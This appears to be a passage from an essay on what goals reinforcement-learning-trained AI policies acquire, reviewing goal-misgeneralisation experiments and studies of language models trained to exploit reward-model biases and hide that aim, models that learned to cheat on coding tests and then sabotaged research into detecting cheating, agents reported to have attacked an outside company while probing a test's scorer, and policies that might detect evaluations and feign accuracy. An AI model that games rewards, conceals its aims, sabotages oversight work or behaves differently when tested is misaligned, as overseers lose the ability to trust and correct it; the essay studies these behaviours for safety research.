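Steven Byrnes has tried to explain what decides between the two outcomes. He considers a type of agent that learns a model of the world, learns which things in it are valuable, and then plans. Current chatbots only partly resemble this. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes it as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon compares the reward that arrives with the reward the agent's desires led it to expect. When the two differ, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. It doesn't understand the world or what any of the desires mean.

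The agent can only desire things that it has concepts for, and reward is one of many such things. Byrnes lists three considerations that affect whether it will come to desire reward itself:

- If credit goes to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives slightly too late to collect much of it.
- Once some concept predicts a reward accurately, there is no surprise left and the editing stops. A child who learns that sweets are rewarding doesn't start to crave certain brain signals on learning, years later, that these predict the same reward.
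- The learning process may favour simple functions of what the agent senses over abstract ideas.

The second consideration could favour accuracy. If the medical policy started with easy questions, accuracy might be the first thing that predicted its scores, and would then remain its goal. But on questions with unwelcome answers, convincing errors would still score 1.79 more than truths, and each unexpected score would change the goal again.

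*Reward button alignment* describes a case where it is easy to predict what an agent will want. If the agent sees a person press a button just before every reward, it will probably come to want the button pressed, much as a few doses of a drug produce a craving. Byrnes calls this an easy case because the button press is conspicuous and always comes at the right moment. A desire to be helpful is much harder to produce, because no single event marks when the agent has helped. Byrnes claims only that a designer could make an agent want the button pressed, which is compatible with Turner's denial that an agent must end up wanting this.

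In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes separates two ways for training to go wrong. In specification gaming, the reward function rewards behaviour the designer didn't want, as the medical score does with convincing errors. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may be fine, but the agent's learned values depart from it in new situations. His example of the second is people who refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be highly rewarding, because it is bad by their learned values. Some people with addictions even take medication that stops the drug from being rewarding.

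Avoiding one failure can make the other worse. The longer training continues, the more closely an agent's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If the company stopped training early, its policy might still aim at accuracy, but that aim would be half-formed and could generalize badly to new cases. Byrnes also notes that the learner can't distinguish punishment for lying from punishment for getting caught lying. He expects it to become averse to getting caught, which is a goal about approval.

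### The coin at the end of the level

The first clear experiments on goal misgeneralisation used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

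In the same year, Shah, Varma and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could watch an expert partner do it. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it lost reward for each mistake.

As we would expect from Turner's argument, neither agent behaved like a reward-seeker. On Dretske's and Papineau's theories, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same reinforced result, so those theories don't settle which one the first agent was pursuing. An interpretationist can also consider the agent's behaviour on the new levels, which a desire to reach the end explains better than a desire for the coin. But the agents were small networks trained from scratch, so they had no concept of a coin or of the designers'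 wishes. Language models do have a concept of what their developers want, which makes the later experiments more relevant.

### A model trained to please reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately gave a language model an unwanted aim. They made up 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on fictional documents about reward models having these biases. They then trained it on answers that exploited 47 of them, without rewarding it in this stage for exploiting the other five.

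The model also exploited the other five. Having 47 separate habits wouldn't explain this, but a single aim of producing whatever reward models score highly would, given what the model had read about their biases. The researchers also trained the model not to admit to this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

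This result is good evidence that a policy can have a goal with fairly abstract content, and that a new belief can change how it pursues that goal. It fits interpretationism, because this is the pattern that leads us to attribute beliefs and desires together. It also fits the view that reference comes from human language, since the model could have learned the concept of a reward model only from text. It is harder to explain if a goal is about whatever results training reinforced, because training reinforced 47 kinds of answer and the goal covered 52. A defender of that theory could say that the reinforced result was "an answer reward models would like", but the second stage of training supports this description no better than it supports a list of the 47.

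The model was pursuing the approval of reward models as it believed them to be, which isn't quite the same as pursuing the score. The biases were fictional, and no reward model was present in the conversations. Because the researchers built this aim on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one like it.

### The same behaviour under a different instruction

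Two papers from 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, changed what a model learned from a set of answers by changing only the instruction in front of them. In one experiment by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these would normally use both. When the researchers added an instruction to speak Spanish during training and removed it afterwards, the model wrote in capitals but mostly in English. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues applied the method to programs written to pass particular tests without solving the general problem. Training with an instruction that asked for such programs made the model less likely to write them when it wasn't asked to.

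Part of the explanation may be that, as in fitting a reward model, training on an example changes a model little if the model already assigns it high probability. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 5% of the time by itself and 90% of the time when told to. The initial push towards Spanish depends on one minus that probability, which the instruction reduces from 0.95 to 0.10. Training then puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

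In both papers the models learned from fixed examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested the idea with reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that they knew it could exploit. At about the same point in training that it learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of quite different misconduct, including cooperating with people who had harmful aims. In a test where it worked on code for research into detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

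The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

If the policy's goal were simply the score, it should have cheated in both runs, as it did, but the instruction should have made little difference to its other behavior. A desire for the score might explain why it sabotaged a tool for catching cheats, but not why it helped people with harmful aims. Theories that infer a policy's goal from the results that were reinforced have a similar difficulty, because both runs rewarded nearly the same result, a program that passed the tests without doing the work.

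Turner's account explains the result better. If reward strengthens the computations behind an action, it matters whether the model cheated in defiance of what people wanted or because they had said it could. The result also fits the idea that a model inherits concepts from human writing, where people who cheat tend to misbehave in other ways. Strengthening a concept such as "an agent that breaks rules" would affect everything pretraining had connected with it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to attach a policy's goals to human value concepts, since the same connections could spread good behaviour from one area to another. But these experiments measured behaviour, and no one has shown that a single internal state was responsible.

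### An interest in the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

Of the four candidates for the medical policy's aim, the score seems to fit this behavior best. An agent that cared only about solving the set problems would have had little reason to study the scorer. But an agent might also study it to find out what the task required, as a student looks at a mark scheme, or out of habit, because learning about graders had helped in training. Statements about reward in a model's written reasoning don't establish what it is aiming at. "To get a higher score, I should do this" might state a final goal or a means to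 some other goal, or it might be a loose way of talking about doing well or a phrase the model picked up from text about AI.

The finding still counts against the strongest version of Turner's view, on which thoughts of reward would be too rare in training to have much effect. His later view would predict it for models that already know they are being graded, and Byrnes's account would predict it if the scorer was the most conspicuous thing that reliably preceded reward. A single incident involving many agents in contact with one another can't show how common such a motive is.

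### Separating the aims

The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that one can find out what a policy pursues by changing its beliefs and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The medical company could train copies of its policy on documents about who or what will assess their answers, and then ask them questions with unwelcome answers. Training on documents would be better than putting the information in the prompt, because a policy might take a remark in the prompt as an instruction.

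| What the policy aims at | It believes ordinary raters will judge | It believes doctors who know the outcome will judge | It believes the reward model overrates a phrase that raters ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score | Convincing error | Accurate answer | Adds the phrase |
| The judges' approval | Convincing error | Accurate answer | No change |
| Accuracy | Accurate answer | Accurate answer | No change |
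| Reassuring the patient | Convincing error | Convincing error | No change |
| Nothing, as it has only habits | Convincing error | Convincing error | No change |

The last two rows are identical, so the company would need another test to tell them apart. It could give the policy a new way to reassure patients, such as arranging a call from a nurse. A policy with the goal of reassuring patients should start using the new method once it learns that the method works, whereas a policy with only a habit of writing soothing answers would carry on as before. Petersen, following Daniel Dennett, makes a similar point about paperclip machines. We don't say that an ordinary one wants to make paperclips, because it stops when the wire runs out, but we might say that about a machine that went looking for more wire.

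The company could run the same tests on policies trained with and without an instruction saying that falsely reassuring patients was acceptable. If both policies had received the same rewards for the same answers but fell in different rows, the reinforced results alone would not determine the goal. If they fell in the same row, Dretske's and Papineau's theories would look stronger. Developers could also edit the policy's internal states for accuracy and approval, if it has them, as they could with a reward model. A policy that aimed at accuracy should change its choice only when its state for accuracy is edited.

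A policy might also detect that the documents were part of a test. If it aimed at approval, it would then have a reason to answer as though it aimed at accuracy, because the testers would approve of that.
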